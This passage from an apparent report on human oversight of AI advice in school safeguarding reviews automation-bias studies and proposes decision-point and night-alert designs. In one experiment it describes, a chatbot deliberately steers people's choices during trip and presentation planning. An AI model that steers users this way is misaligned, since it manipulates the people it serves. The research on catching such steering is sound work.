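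*Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) reports that two outside researchers carried out an ethical analysis before the county launched the tool, and that an independent evaluation followed. *The Number That Knocks* (2026), an investigation by Project Milk Carton, a newsletter that campaigns against such scores, reported in July 2026 that a federal inquiry into possible disability discrimination by the tool had been open since 2022 and had produced no public findings. The concern is understandable because the tool uses behavioural health records, but an open inquiry does not establish whether the tool discriminates. Meanwhile, the federal government has offered child welfare agencies up to ten awards of $400,000 to $600,000 each to pilot predictive analytics.

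### Discretion in two later studies

Workers sometimes reject a score for general reasons rather than reasons specific to the case. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) used word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to history and had no information about the context, and they rarely changed their decision.

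Those explanations are often true of such tools. But a worker can give them whether the score is right or wrong, so a worker who does has not necessarily found a mistake. In the 14-year-old's case, a DSL could dismiss a warning based on the old note by saying "that's only history", when that history might be the reason not to ring.

A randomised trial gives better grounds for optimism. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied a similar tool in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers decide together which reports to investigate. For 17 months, software randomly determined whether the team could see each household's score. The trial covered 4,681 children. Teams could ignore the score, but they consulted it in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

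Children whose scores were available went on to have about 13 injury-related hospital admissions per 100 children, compared with 17 in the control group, or 21% fewer. That difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068), but the difference in a combined index of six kinds of hospital visit met it (p = 0.046). A temporary failure prevented the team from seeing some children's scores, and those children had outcomes similar to the control group's. This makes it more likely that the score itself caused the improvement.

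The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall or investigating high-scoring children more often. Their notes suggest that the score gave them a quick summary of a family's past, so they could spend more of the discussion on what had changed since. The software did not use the current allegation, so the teams always had information that the score did not reflect. Access to the score also appeared to reduce needless investigations of Black children with low scores, although only 170 of the children were Black.

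Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the tool did better than the tool would have alone. This estimate depends on modelling, because the county could not legally let software decide. The study also belongs to a research programme led by the tool's designers.

The designers describe a third example, from Los Angeles, in CELCIS's webinar *Emerging Insights*. Supervisors there each oversee 20 to 40 open investigations, and three of the county's 19 regional offices began emailing them when software found a complicated history. One supervisor had needed 41 clicks to gather the same history by hand. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the designers, reported over 20% fewer deaths and near-deaths in those offices, though other differences between the offices could explain some of this. The software again directed a person's attention to a case, which the person then examined.

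### When people follow bad advice

Experiments with doctors have been less reassuring. They can show more directly whether people catch errors, because the researchers know which advice is wrong.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Real software might be wrong less often, and the early run of correct suggestions was designed to build trust.

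Training in AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others, and named the correct diagnosis first in 76% of cases, against 91%.

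These averages understate the effect of a bad answer, because half of the advice in the faulty group was sound. If both groups did equally well on the sound cases, the gap in reasoning scores on the three faulty ones was about 23 points. The doctors did not have to use the advice, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group consulted it. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether faulty advice was worse than none. In a 2026 trial with 72 doctors, warning signals beside the advice raised scores by 7.6 points.

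### Citations can make bad advice harder to reject

A trial from August 2026 is especially relevant to a counsellor who asks software for the rules. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 doctors 16 questions each about skin disease. The doctors first answered alone. They then saw the software's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answers. Their average accuracy rose from 71% to 83%.

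The average does not show how doctors handled disagreements with the software. The table covers the cases where only the doctor or only the software was right at first.

| What the doctor did | At least one citation seemed to support the software | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the software's correct answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept their own correct answer against the software's wrong one | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

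Doctors rejected nearly all of the bad advice that looked unsupported, but when a citation seemed to support it, they usually gave up a correct answer. The exact percentages are uncertain because the numbers in the bottom row are small and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Doctors may also have improved partly because they saw each question twice.

An English counsellor runs the same risk if a search returns the American code, because the passage is genuine and appears to support advice to inform the parents.

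### Evidence from ordinary work

People also fail to catch bad advice at work, although planted errors may be more frequent or more persuasive than those staff meet in practice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 patient records from 16 Kenyan clinics that used a language model in 2024. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final record. In 118 records, however, the clinician's first notes contained a risk that was no longer in the final version. A recommendation in the record does not prove that the clinician acted on it or that a patient came to harm.

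Rates of automation bias differ partly because researchers divide by different totals. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a rate of 7% in an experiment where experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. The experts dropped a correct judgement for a wrong suggestion in 38 of 560 assessments. That total includes assessments in which the software was right or the expert was already wrong, so 7% is not the chance of giving in to bad advice. Correct suggestions repaired 29 judgements, fewer than the 38 that wrong suggestions spoiled. Time pressure did not make the experts give in more often, but it made their errors larger.

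*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real consultations. It found no systematic difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and the notes of those who did not, which is evidence against wholesale copying. The researchers did not plant errors, so the trial could not test whether doctors would have caught them.

Researchers have studied errors of omission less, perhaps because there is no bad advice to plant. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* describes a mammography study in which readers took the absence of a computer prompt as a reason not to call a patient back. In *Empowering Social Service with AI* (2025), social service practitioners tried out an AI tool. One of them, who knew that an assessment of a family conflict should cover violence, read the tool's version and asked, "Where is the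 violence?" A colleague worried that junior staff would fail to recognise poor output. The counsellor in the running example also needs to check for what is missing when reading a summary of the child's file.

No comparable trial with planted errors appears to exist for school counsellors or DSLs. Trials of doctors answering written questions are an imperfect substitute, because those doctors cannot talk to the patient, while a counsellor can talk to the child again.

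### When a person and software do better together

If people catch some of the software's errors but introduce others, a person using software may not do better than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, software alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average performances divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

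People and AI working together did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 than whichever was better alone. The result depended heavily on which of the two that was. When people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, and together they reached only 69%, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust advice about it. Explanations and confidence ratings made no significant difference on average.

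Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, but this finding is exploratory because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

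Neither analysis implies that a school should let the stronger party decide alone. Most of the experiments had a checkable correct answer, whereas two competent DSLs can disagree about whether calling home was right even after the event. Which party is stronger also depends on the task. Software is better at finding one worrying message among thousands, while the counsellor is better placed to learn what home is like now because the counsellor can ask. The results therefore support giving each the part it does best, but offer little support for having software propose the whole decision and a person check it.

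### Which advantages the counsellor would have

The child welfare studies and the experiments differ in several ways, so nobody can say which difference matters most. The most plausible candidate is access to independent information. The call workers could check the score against a live account and the original records, while the doctors in the experiments had only a written case and, in some trials, reference works.

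| Condition | Allegheny and Colorado | Counsellor with the 14-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Information apart from the software's output | The report itself and the original records | Good for what the child says; poor for an old note that the search missed |
| Freedom to reject the advice | Yes, but in Allegheny the highest scores needed a supervisor's approval | Yes, unless the software has already contacted home |
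| A second person | A supervisor or a team | The DSL |
| Practice without the software | Allegheny's workers had it | Experienced counsellors have it; new ones may not |
| Feedback on past decisions | Neither study tested its effect | Slow and incomplete |

The counsellor's main advantage is the conversation with the child, which can expose a false report of suicidal intent and may bring out what a search missed. The designated safeguarding lead (DSL) provides a second chance to catch mistakes, but if the DSL reads only the same summary as the counsellor, both will miss whatever it leaves out.

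People also need time to disagree with the software. At their busiest, Sonar's coaches may be free to reject a suggested reply but lack the time to think of a better one.

Feedback is the condition the counsellor most clearly lacks. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained. A counsellor who rings the mother may hear that the call went badly, but one who waits may never find out whether calling would have been better. Serious outcomes are also rare, so a counsellor could wrongly reject ten warnings, see no harm follow, and conclude that the software warns too often.

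### Why override rates say little about oversight

Managers who want proof that staff are thinking for themselves may count how often staff override the software. A rate of zero over hundreds of varied cases would be suspicious, but a higher rate is not necessarily better. Suppose two schools each receive 100 recommendations, of which 15 are wrong.

| | School A | School B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 12 | 3 |
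| Good recommendations overridden | 8 | 17 |
| Override rate | 20% | 20% |
| Bad decisions that remain | 11 | 29 |

The schools have the same override rate, but School A's staff reduced the number of bad decisions from 15 to 11, while School B's staff nearly doubled it. This problem also occurs in practice. In the skin disease trial, doctors failed to adopt the software's correct answer 61 times and rightly rejected a wrong one 31 times, so about two-thirds of those refusals were mistakes, even though the software improved the doctors' accuracy overall.

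Counts of edits are no more informative. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) studied an Indian crisis line where software drafts replies for counsellors to send, change or discard. In 70.5% of 94,209 messages, the counsellor had either rejected the draft or made no substantial change to it. The researchers set these messages aside as a single group, so the figure doesn't show how often counsellors rejected drafts.

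Counsellors removed a question from 55% of the drafts they rewrote, making this the most common change. This often made sense, because too many questions early in a conversation can feel like an interrogation. But the figure would also include a counsellor removing a question about safety at home from a reply to the 14-year-old. The study did not test whether the edits corrected errors. Counsellors were divided about drafts in cases of self-injury or suicidal thoughts, with 20% saying the software helped most in these cases and 14% saying it helped least.

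Errors of omission do not appear in an override rate, because the software made no recommendation for staff to reject. To find them, someone has to read the original files for a sample of cases that produced no alert. A school could test for the other two kinds of error by planting mistakes in training cases, as the researchers in Pakistan did, and counting both the bad advice that staff accept and the good advice they refuse. The training cases should use invented children, because an error planted in a real child's file could lead staff to call that child's home.

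## How should the decision point be designed so that the professional really decides?

People catch more of the software's mistakes when they have information of their own, freedom to disagree and time to use both. A school can build some of these conditions into the decision point, the moment when a counsellor or designated safeguarding lead (DSL) decides what to do about what they have heard and read. Most experiments on designing decision points gave members of the public low-stakes tasks, so the results are a better guide to how people treat advice on a screen than to how a DSL would handle a frightened child.

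### Interrupting a hasty judgement

Medicine and aviation have long used checklists and pauses to stop people acting on their first idea. Psychologists call these devices *cognitive forcing functions*, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) recounts how designers of AI tools have since borrowed them. In an early test, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 American adults picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals. A simulated AI advised them and was wrong about a quarter of the meals. Some people saw the advice and an explanation immediately. The three forcing designs made people answer before they saw the advice, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

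| | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Right ingredient, meals with wrong advice | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the wrong advice | 64% | 48% | – |

Forcing helped people resist wrong advice, but on those meals they still did worse than people with no AI. Over all the meals it made no difference, probably because forcing also makes people reject some good advice, a drawback that *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out. The averages in the table imply that accuracy on meals with sound advice fell from roughly 72% to 67%. On those figures, forcing raises overall accuracy only if more than about a fifth of the advice is wrong. A school might still want it for software that is wrong less often than that, if following bad advice would do much more harm than rejecting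 good advice, as when the advice is to ring a violent home.

Participants gave their lowest ratings to the designs that protected them best, so staff may press to remove a step that works. Forcing may also help some people more than others. On the full task, which included choosing a substitute ingredient, only people who enjoy effortful thinking gained significantly when the advice was wrong, but both groups gained about equally on the simpler task in the table. In a study of loan decisions, Cau (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy or mental workload between people who enjoy effortful thinking and others, so a school has little reason to choose reviewers by this trait.

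### Judging first

The simplest way to make the professional decide is to have the counsellor record a judgement before the software shows anything. This works against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer a person sees. *Suicide Risk Assessments* warns that a "high risk" rating can add unjustified weight to a clinician's decision when the case is uncertain. A counsellor who has already written "no sign of immediate danger, unsure about home" at least has their own judgement to compare with the rating.

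Some direct evidence supports this order. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020) describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which people did best when they made a preliminary decision before seeing the system's advice. But in the meal experiment, answering first did not differ significantly from clicking or waiting.

Judging first can also make a mistake harder to correct. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted AI triage advice more, and accepted it more often, when it matched expert judgement. Suppose the counsellor writes "ring the mother" and the software then proposes the same. The agreement feels like confirmation, but neither the counsellor nor the software may have had the old note. The counsellor should therefore also record on the form what fact would change their mind. "If anyone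 at home has hurt the child" is a useful answer because it shows the counsellor what to find out next.

Asking professionals to decide before they see the AI's advice also slows them down. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency medicine, discusses research suggesting that giving advice before a first decision may better balance speed and accuracy under time pressure. In the 14-year-old's case, there are three minutes for a written judgement, but a coach who is texting with a child in immediate danger should see an alert at once.

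### Sources and options in place of a verdict

Software can show the counsellor the rule and the file entry without adding a recommendation such as "inform the mother today". The counsellor then has to read the material to reach a conclusion. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments on a related idea, partial explanations that leave people something to work out. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions.

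Fuller explanations can make people trust an AI's answer too much. *Who Does What?* cites research by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led people to overestimate how accurate a language model's answers were. Citations carry a similar risk, as the skin disease trial showed. The screen should therefore show the original passage, with its date, author and the country it applies to, rather than a paraphrase with a link. It should also list what the search could not open. If the screen shows "No entry found; restricted child protection file not searched" instead of "no concerns recorded", the DSL knows where to look next.

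If the software does propose actions, it can offer several and give a reason against each. Doctors do something similar when they rule out an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. For the 14-year-old, "inform a parent today" would appear beside "dangerous if the violence is real and continuing", and "wait until morning" beside "leaves the child without extra supervision tonight". This makes the counsellor compare harms instead of approving or rejecting one proposal.

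Staff may treat the list of options as complete. If it omits asking children's social care for advice, the DSL is more likely to either ring home or do nothing, so the form needs a blank line for another course of action. The reasons against can also mislead if every option has one objection of the same length, because a small inconvenience then looks as important as a serious risk. None of the experiments described here tested such a list in safeguarding, so the case for it rests on reasoning.

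### Reasons, defaults and one-sided effort

Many systems ask for a reason only when a person departs from the advice. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of requiring extra work only for disagreement. They asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions reports. Half of them had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. That half marked fewer figures as wrong than the others, and so accepted more errors.

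They also raised fewer false objections, and their overall accuracy was no worse (68% against 66%). Requiring extra effort for one choice therefore moves people towards the other, and whether that helps depends on which mistake matters more. The supervisor's approval in Allegheny County added effort to only one choice in this way. In the 14-year-old's case, a form that requires an explanation only for *not* ringing the mother would favour ringing her, which is the one step that nobody can undo.

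Requiring a reason whether the professional accepts or rejects the recommendation removes that bias. "I agree with the recommendation" should not count as a reason. The entry should contain a fact about the child, such as "lives with the mother, and says she is the person to tell". Writing it takes a minute or two, and busy staff will paste in stock phrases if they have to do it for every message. A service should therefore require reasons only for decisions such as breaking confidence, contacting the family or closing an alert.

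A preselected answer is another form of one-sided effort, since accepting it takes one click and changing it takes several. *Artificial intelligence in the psychologist's toolkit* recommends presenting AI output as a draft without authority and making clinicians actively confirm or edit anything of clinical consequence. This is advice rather than a test result, but it is easy to follow. The software can safely fill in today's date, but the fields for urgency and for whom to tell should start empty. It should not offer an "approve all" button or a countdown that sends a message home when time runs out.

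### A second person who has not heard the answer

English procedure already brings in a second person, the DSL, who adds more if they form a separate view. Suppose the counsellor and the DSL would each miss a certain kind of mistake 40% of the time. If their misses are independent, both will miss it 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). If the DSL reads the same summary and first hears "I think we should ring Mum", the figure could be close to 40%, and the second review would have taken up a senior colleague's time with little benefit.

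The counsellor should give the designated safeguarding lead (DSL) the facts before the conclusion. The DSL should open the original entries, including any that the counsellor has no right to see. This takes a few minutes, and it can weaken responsibility because each professional may assume that the other has checked the file. The form should therefore record who checked what.

### Prompts that make people reflect

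Recent results are less encouraging about prompts that ask for a written reflection. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer their choices. People who got no warning followed its steering 71.7% of the time. A brief warning at the relevant moment cut this to 53.7%. When the warning also required a written reply, the rate was not detectably different from the rate with no warning.

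One possible explanation is that writing the reply used up attention that people needed for the chatbot's message, but the experiment did not measure attention. Each version had only 30 participants, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Warning people before they began did not significantly reduce compliance either. *AI Watchdog* also cites a 2026 experiment by Vejandla and colleagues on mental health emergencies, a subject much closer to a counsellor's work than carbohydrates. In that experiment, cognitive forcing failed to protect decisions from biased AI.

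A short, specific prompt at the right moment will probably work better. Before staff first contact any family about a disclosure, the software could display the question, "Has someone spoken to the child alone about safety at home?" The question should appear whether or not the software has found a note. If the same box appeared before every email to a parent, staff would soon close it without reading it.

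The software can also comment on the counsellor's own words. *First, Do No Harm* (Xu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) presents an AI supervisor that finds an ethical mistake in a novice's reply and explains the risk. In one example, a client hints at suicidal thoughts and the novice answers that the client's family surely loves them. The reply sounds kind but closes the subject. A counsellor who told the 14-year-old "I'm sure your parents will understand" could make the same mistake about violence at home. After receiving such feedback, counselling students felt more capable in all eight skills the study asked about. Their self-ratings are weak evidence of skill, but this practice takes place before a real child is waiting for an answer.

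### How much time the professional has

Each of these steps takes time that a service may not have. Sonar told Common Sense Media that its coaches average about 15 active threads an hour and may have 30 or more at peak times, after school and on weekday evenings. If every thread needed attention, a coach would have about four minutes for each child on average and at most two at peak times.

The calculation is crude because it treats all children alike, when one may need 20 minutes and another a single sentence. A pupil may also send one message and then stop. Sonar says that only some threads need direct attention at any moment, and that it adjusts staffing when cases become more numerous or serious.

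A coach's peak workload matters more than the average because there is so little slack. If an ordinary thread takes a minute and a half, 30 threads take 45 minutes, and a child who then needs 20 minutes of undivided attention pushes the work past the hour. With 15 threads, the same crisis would leave 17.5 minutes to spare.

A service can turn this into a limit. If it reserves *r* minutes an hour for a crisis and an ordinary thread takes *m* minutes, one coach can handle (60 − *r*)/*m* threads. With 20 minutes reserved, a coach can handle 26 threads at a minute and a half each, but only 13 at three minutes each. The service should include careful reading when it measures *m*, because timing rushed coaches would set the limit too high and keep them rushing. It also needs to specify who takes over the other threads during a crisis and how many licensed clinicians are on duty at the peak.

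Forcing designs have to fit into the same hour. A 30-second wait before every suggested reply would add up to 45 minutes across 30 threads with three replies each. Coaches could answer someone else during the wait, but then they would not be using it to think. It makes more sense to let routine replies through quickly and slow down the few decisions that could harm a child.

### When an alert arrives at night

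Sonar reports that 77% of its young users engage late at night or early in the morning, outside the school hours that a DSL or deputy should cover. The evening alert to Brittani Phillips in Florida led to help because she saw it. A school needs to know what will happen if the person who receives such an alert is asleep.

The first step is to separate delivery from acknowledgement. A delivered text shows only that the phone was switched on. Someone has to press a button that means "I am dealing with this", and the alert has to go to someone else if nobody does. The times below are illustrative, and a school should agree its own with the people who would have to meet them.

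| Time since the alert | If nobody has acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| 0 minutes | The software rings the professional on call |
| 5 minutes | It also rings a named deputy |
| 10 minutes | It passes the alert to a staffed night service that has agreed in advance to take it |

The chain of alerts has to end with a person who is awake and can call the emergency services. A school that cannot arrange this should not promise monitoring at night. It should tell pupils plainly, before they type anything, that staff will not read their messages until morning.

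The system must never send an alert home automatically because staff haven't responded. Under a rule such as "notify the parent if nobody answers within 15 minutes", it would do so when no person was there to stop it. In the 14-year-old's case, the alert could go out in the middle of the night to the adult the child fears. Unanswered alerts should go to more professionals instead.

The person on night duty will probably not have the child protection file. The contact record can carry a short marker, such as "speak to the DSL before contacting family", which protects the child without revealing why. The marker would help only if somebody set it and kept it up to date, and the night service would need a number that the DSL answers. If the child's life is in immediate danger and the DSL cannot be reached, the person on duty calls an ambulance and tells the crew that home may not be safe.

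Software may act alone to show a crisis line's number, keep the conversation open, ring the professional on call and record the times. It should show the number itself. Common Sense Media found that one consumer app repeatedly urged users in danger to seek help but never gave a hotline number. Alongside says that its revised alerts about eating disorders go straight to the school, without its own staff reviewing them first. This is reasonable if a trained person receives the alert and the pupil knew beforehand that it could happen. Software should not contact a parent, call the police, lower a risk rating or close an alert without a person's decision. It also should not tell a child that help is coming before somebody has said so.

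An alert should also stay open, overnight if necessary, until a named person closes it. Common Sense Media recommends that serious disclosures carry over from one chat session to the next, so that the system doesn't treat a pupil who returns in the morning as a new user.

### The 14-year-old's case from 10 a.m. to the end of school

Suppose the 14-year-old speaks to the counsellor at an English school at 10 a.m. on a Tuesday, and lessons end at 3.30 p.m. The child needs no urgent medical care and says, when asked in private, that things at home are "fine now". The schedule below is one reasonable arrangement, not an official standard.

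| Time | What people do | What the software shows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The counsellor listens, checks for injury and immediate danger, explains the limits of confidentiality and asks about home | Nothing | Counsellor, who can call 999 without permission |
| 10:30 | A colleague stays with the child while the counsellor writes a first judgement | An empty form | Counsellor |
| 10:33 | The counsellor gives the DSL the facts, and the DSL notes a separate view before they compare | Nothing | DSL |
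| 10:45 | Both read the sources; the DSL opens the restricted file and rings the author of the note | The current English rule, the original entries and a list of what it could not search | DSL |
| 11:15 | The DSL asks children's social care for advice | The telephone number | DSL, with a social worker's advice |
| 11:45 | The DSL chooses a course and writes down the reason | Several courses, a reason against each, none selected | DSL |
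| 12:00 | The counsellor and the DSL talk to the child | Plain wording that they can adapt | DSL decides whether to tell; the child helps decide how |
| 14:30 | If it is safe, a parent comes to the school | Nothing | DSL |
| 15:15 | The counsellor and the DSL correct and sign the record | A draft made from their notes | Both, each for their own part |

The design adds about eight minutes to the staff's work: three for the counsellor's first judgement, two for the designated safeguarding lead's separate view and three for the written reason. Staff spend most of the day finding out what the child's home is like, which software can't speed up much.

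In this version, the DSL learns that the note concerned the father's flat. The parents have separated and the child lives with the mother. Children's social care has no current concern about the mother and sees no reason to delay. If the note had concerned the mother's home, the DSL would not invite her in, and would agree with children's social care before 3.30 p.m. on where the child could safely spend the night. The two DSLs who disagreed about "fine now" could still disagree here, but each would have had to say what they thought the child's words showed.

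At noon the counsellor might say, "I can't keep this between us, because I'm worried about you. We'd like to tell your mum today. Is there anything that would make that unsafe?" The question gives the child another chance to mention violence, and the DSL has to be ready to change the plan if the answer raises a concern. If the child agrees, they can choose whether they or the counsellor speaks first, and which details stay private. If the child refuses, the DSL explains the decision, writes down the objection and arranges for the counsellor to see the child first thing on Wednesday.

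Besides the usual entries, the record keeps both first judgements with their times, the sources on the screen, the search terms and the files that the software could not open. It also gives the course chosen, the main alternative rejected, the reasons for both and the time of the next review. Nobody can edit a first judgement afterwards, though they can add to it. As a result, a counsellor who fears that an early guess will count against them may write something too vague to be useful. Managers can reduce that fear by treating a change of mind as normal.

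A disclosure at 3 p.m. would leave half an hour. The counsellor would skip the written first judgement and go straight to the DSL, but the question about home and the call to children's social care would remain. If the child were in immediate danger, the counsellor would call 999 and complete the form later.

### Testing whether the arrangement works

The school has to test its workflow, because even a well-planned one can fail when staff are busy. If it does this by planting errors in training cases, the kind of error matters. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could recognise only by understanding the rules. A test full of misspelt names would therefore overstate how well staff catch errors. The school should plant an American rule in an English case, a passage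 that omits the condition about additional risk, and a summary that leaves out the old note.

One school's results will be imprecise. If its staff catch 16 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly lie between 58% and 92%. Several schools that use the same software could pool their results.

Common Sense Media suggests that Sonar train its coaches on common AI errors, reward them for catching flawed suggestions and review its logs. The evidence for rewards is weak. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a chance at a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate, but the offer had no meaningful effect. A larger reward might do more, but it could also teach staff to find fault with good advice.

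Reading time is a poor measure of attention. In the same experiment, people spent an average of 55 seconds on a screen whether they judged it correctly or not, although those who took longer over the whole task were somewhat more accurate. Fischer and Schraffenberger write in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?* that there is not yet a simple way to measure mental engagement. They propose a questionnaire, but tired staff may misjudge their own attention. It is more informative to compare the locked first judgement with the final decision and ask experienced DSLs who do not know the outcome whether each change was an improvement.

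For alerts, the school should measure the time from the disclosure to acknowledgement and then to a person's first contact with the child. It should report the longest wait, because an average can hide a serious delay. If staff answer nine alerts in five minutes each and the tenth after nine hours, the median is five minutes and the mean is just under an hour. The school should also run unannounced drills at night and in the holidays, with an invented pupil and the night service's agreement.

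The tests should also be repeated once the software is in use. The warning system in *AI Watchdog* matched the researchers' labels 92% of the time when they selected it, but only about 80% during the experiment.

Missed cases are the hardest to find. When a parent, a friend or a hospital tells the school about self-harm it did not know about, someone should check what the software had received and what it had shown to staff. Reading a random sample of the cases that produced no alert gives only a rough answer. If a sample of 100 contains no missed risk, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. In the invented school of 1,000 pupils, where 933 had no alert, that would be up to 28 children. A bigger sample would narrow the range but would also mean reading more private messages from children who are probably fine. Before anyone starts reading, the school should decide how large the sample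 will be and what result would make it switch a feature off.

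## What makes the professional responsible for the consequences?

Even a carefully tested arrangement will sometimes fail. Suppose a staff member contacts the 14-year-old's home, the old note turns out to be right, and a violent parent hurts the child that evening. The parent is most to blame. But colleagues, relatives and perhaps an inquiry will also ask whether the professional who made contact is responsible, and they may mean any of four things by "responsible".

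The professional *caused* the harm if it would not have happened without the phone call. They are *blameworthy* if they deserve criticism for it, which depends on what they knew and what else they could have done. A receptionist who connects the call helps to cause the harm but deserves no blame. The professional's *role* may also require them to answer for the harm. A designated safeguarding lead (DSL) answers for a school's safeguarding even when a deputy made the phone call, so a DSL who was off sick may have to account for a call they knew nothing about. The professional may also face *liability*, meaning legal exposure to damages or penalties for harm. Liability has its own legal tests, some of which do not require fault.

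### Three ways to make the same mistake

A person usually deserves blame only if they had control over what they did, knew the relevant facts and had a real chance to act otherwise. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) sets out roughly these conditions before turning to machines that learn. The table applies the conditions to three versions of the case, all set in a school where the counsellor may contact parents directly. The child comes to the same harm in each version.

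| What the counsellor does | Control | Knowledge | Real alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores good advice: the software shows the note and suggests asking about home first, but the counsellor rings at once | Yes | The note is on the screen | Yes, ask the child |
| Follows bad advice after checking: the software reports no concerns and suggests ringing | Yes | Lacks the crucial fact | Yes, but with no visible reason to take it |
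| Approves a drafted message home with no time to read it | One click | Does not know what the draft contains | Depends on what happens to drafts that nobody approves |

The counsellor who ignores the good advice deserves blame for skipping a question that would have taken a few minutes, not for disobeying the software. A counsellor with no software and only a paper copy of the note would be equally at fault for skipping it. One who had already asked the child in private and heard a convincing answer could reasonably have rejected the advice. Skipping the question would have been just as careless if the parent had been harmless, though nobody would have complained.

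The counsellor who checked did almost everything right. They opened the cited rule, confirmed that it was current, asked the child about home and consulted a colleague. But the note was in a restricted file that the tool could not open, and nothing on the screen showed this. They deserve little or no blame, though they still helped to cause the harm and still owe the child an explanation. If the screen had shown "restricted file not searched" and they had carried on regardless, they could deserve more blame, because they would have been responsible for not knowing what the file contained.

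The hardest case to judge is a draft that the counsellor approved without reading. If an unapproved draft waits, the counsellor could have left it until the morning, and approving it unread was careless. But suppose a manager expects 40 approvals an hour and disciplines anyone who falls behind. If a careful reading takes three minutes, the counsellor would need two hours to do each hour's work, and most of the blame belongs to the manager. A counsellor who knew for weeks that nobody was reading the drafts and told no one may still bear some of it.

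### Can blame go missing altogether?

When a counsellor checks properly and the call still ends in harm, it may seem that nobody is to blame. Matthias argues that learning machines will make such cases common. Normally, a manufacturer hands over control of a machine with an operating manual, and the operator becomes responsible for what the machine does in ordinary use. The manufacturer remains responsible if the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this arrangement because neither party can predict what it will do. Matthias calls the result a *responsibility gap*. He thinks society cannot give up such machines, so its moral practice and laws have to address the gap.

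Matthias argues in a footnote against the obvious solution of having a human expert check every output. He says that people build these machines for places where no expert is available, and that nobody would need a machine if an expert could always supervise it. The argument doesn't hold for drafting, because checking a note can take less time than writing it. It applies better to alerts, since a counsellor who had time to read every message that pupils type would have little use for software that flags a few of them.

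Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon deliberately bombed soldiers who had surrendered. The programmers may have warned buyers of the risk, and they no longer control a machine that learns from experience, much as parents no longer control their grown children. The commanding officer sent the machine into battle but did not choose its target. The machine cannot be held responsible either, because only something that can suffer can be punished. Sparrow holds that a war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and therefore concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

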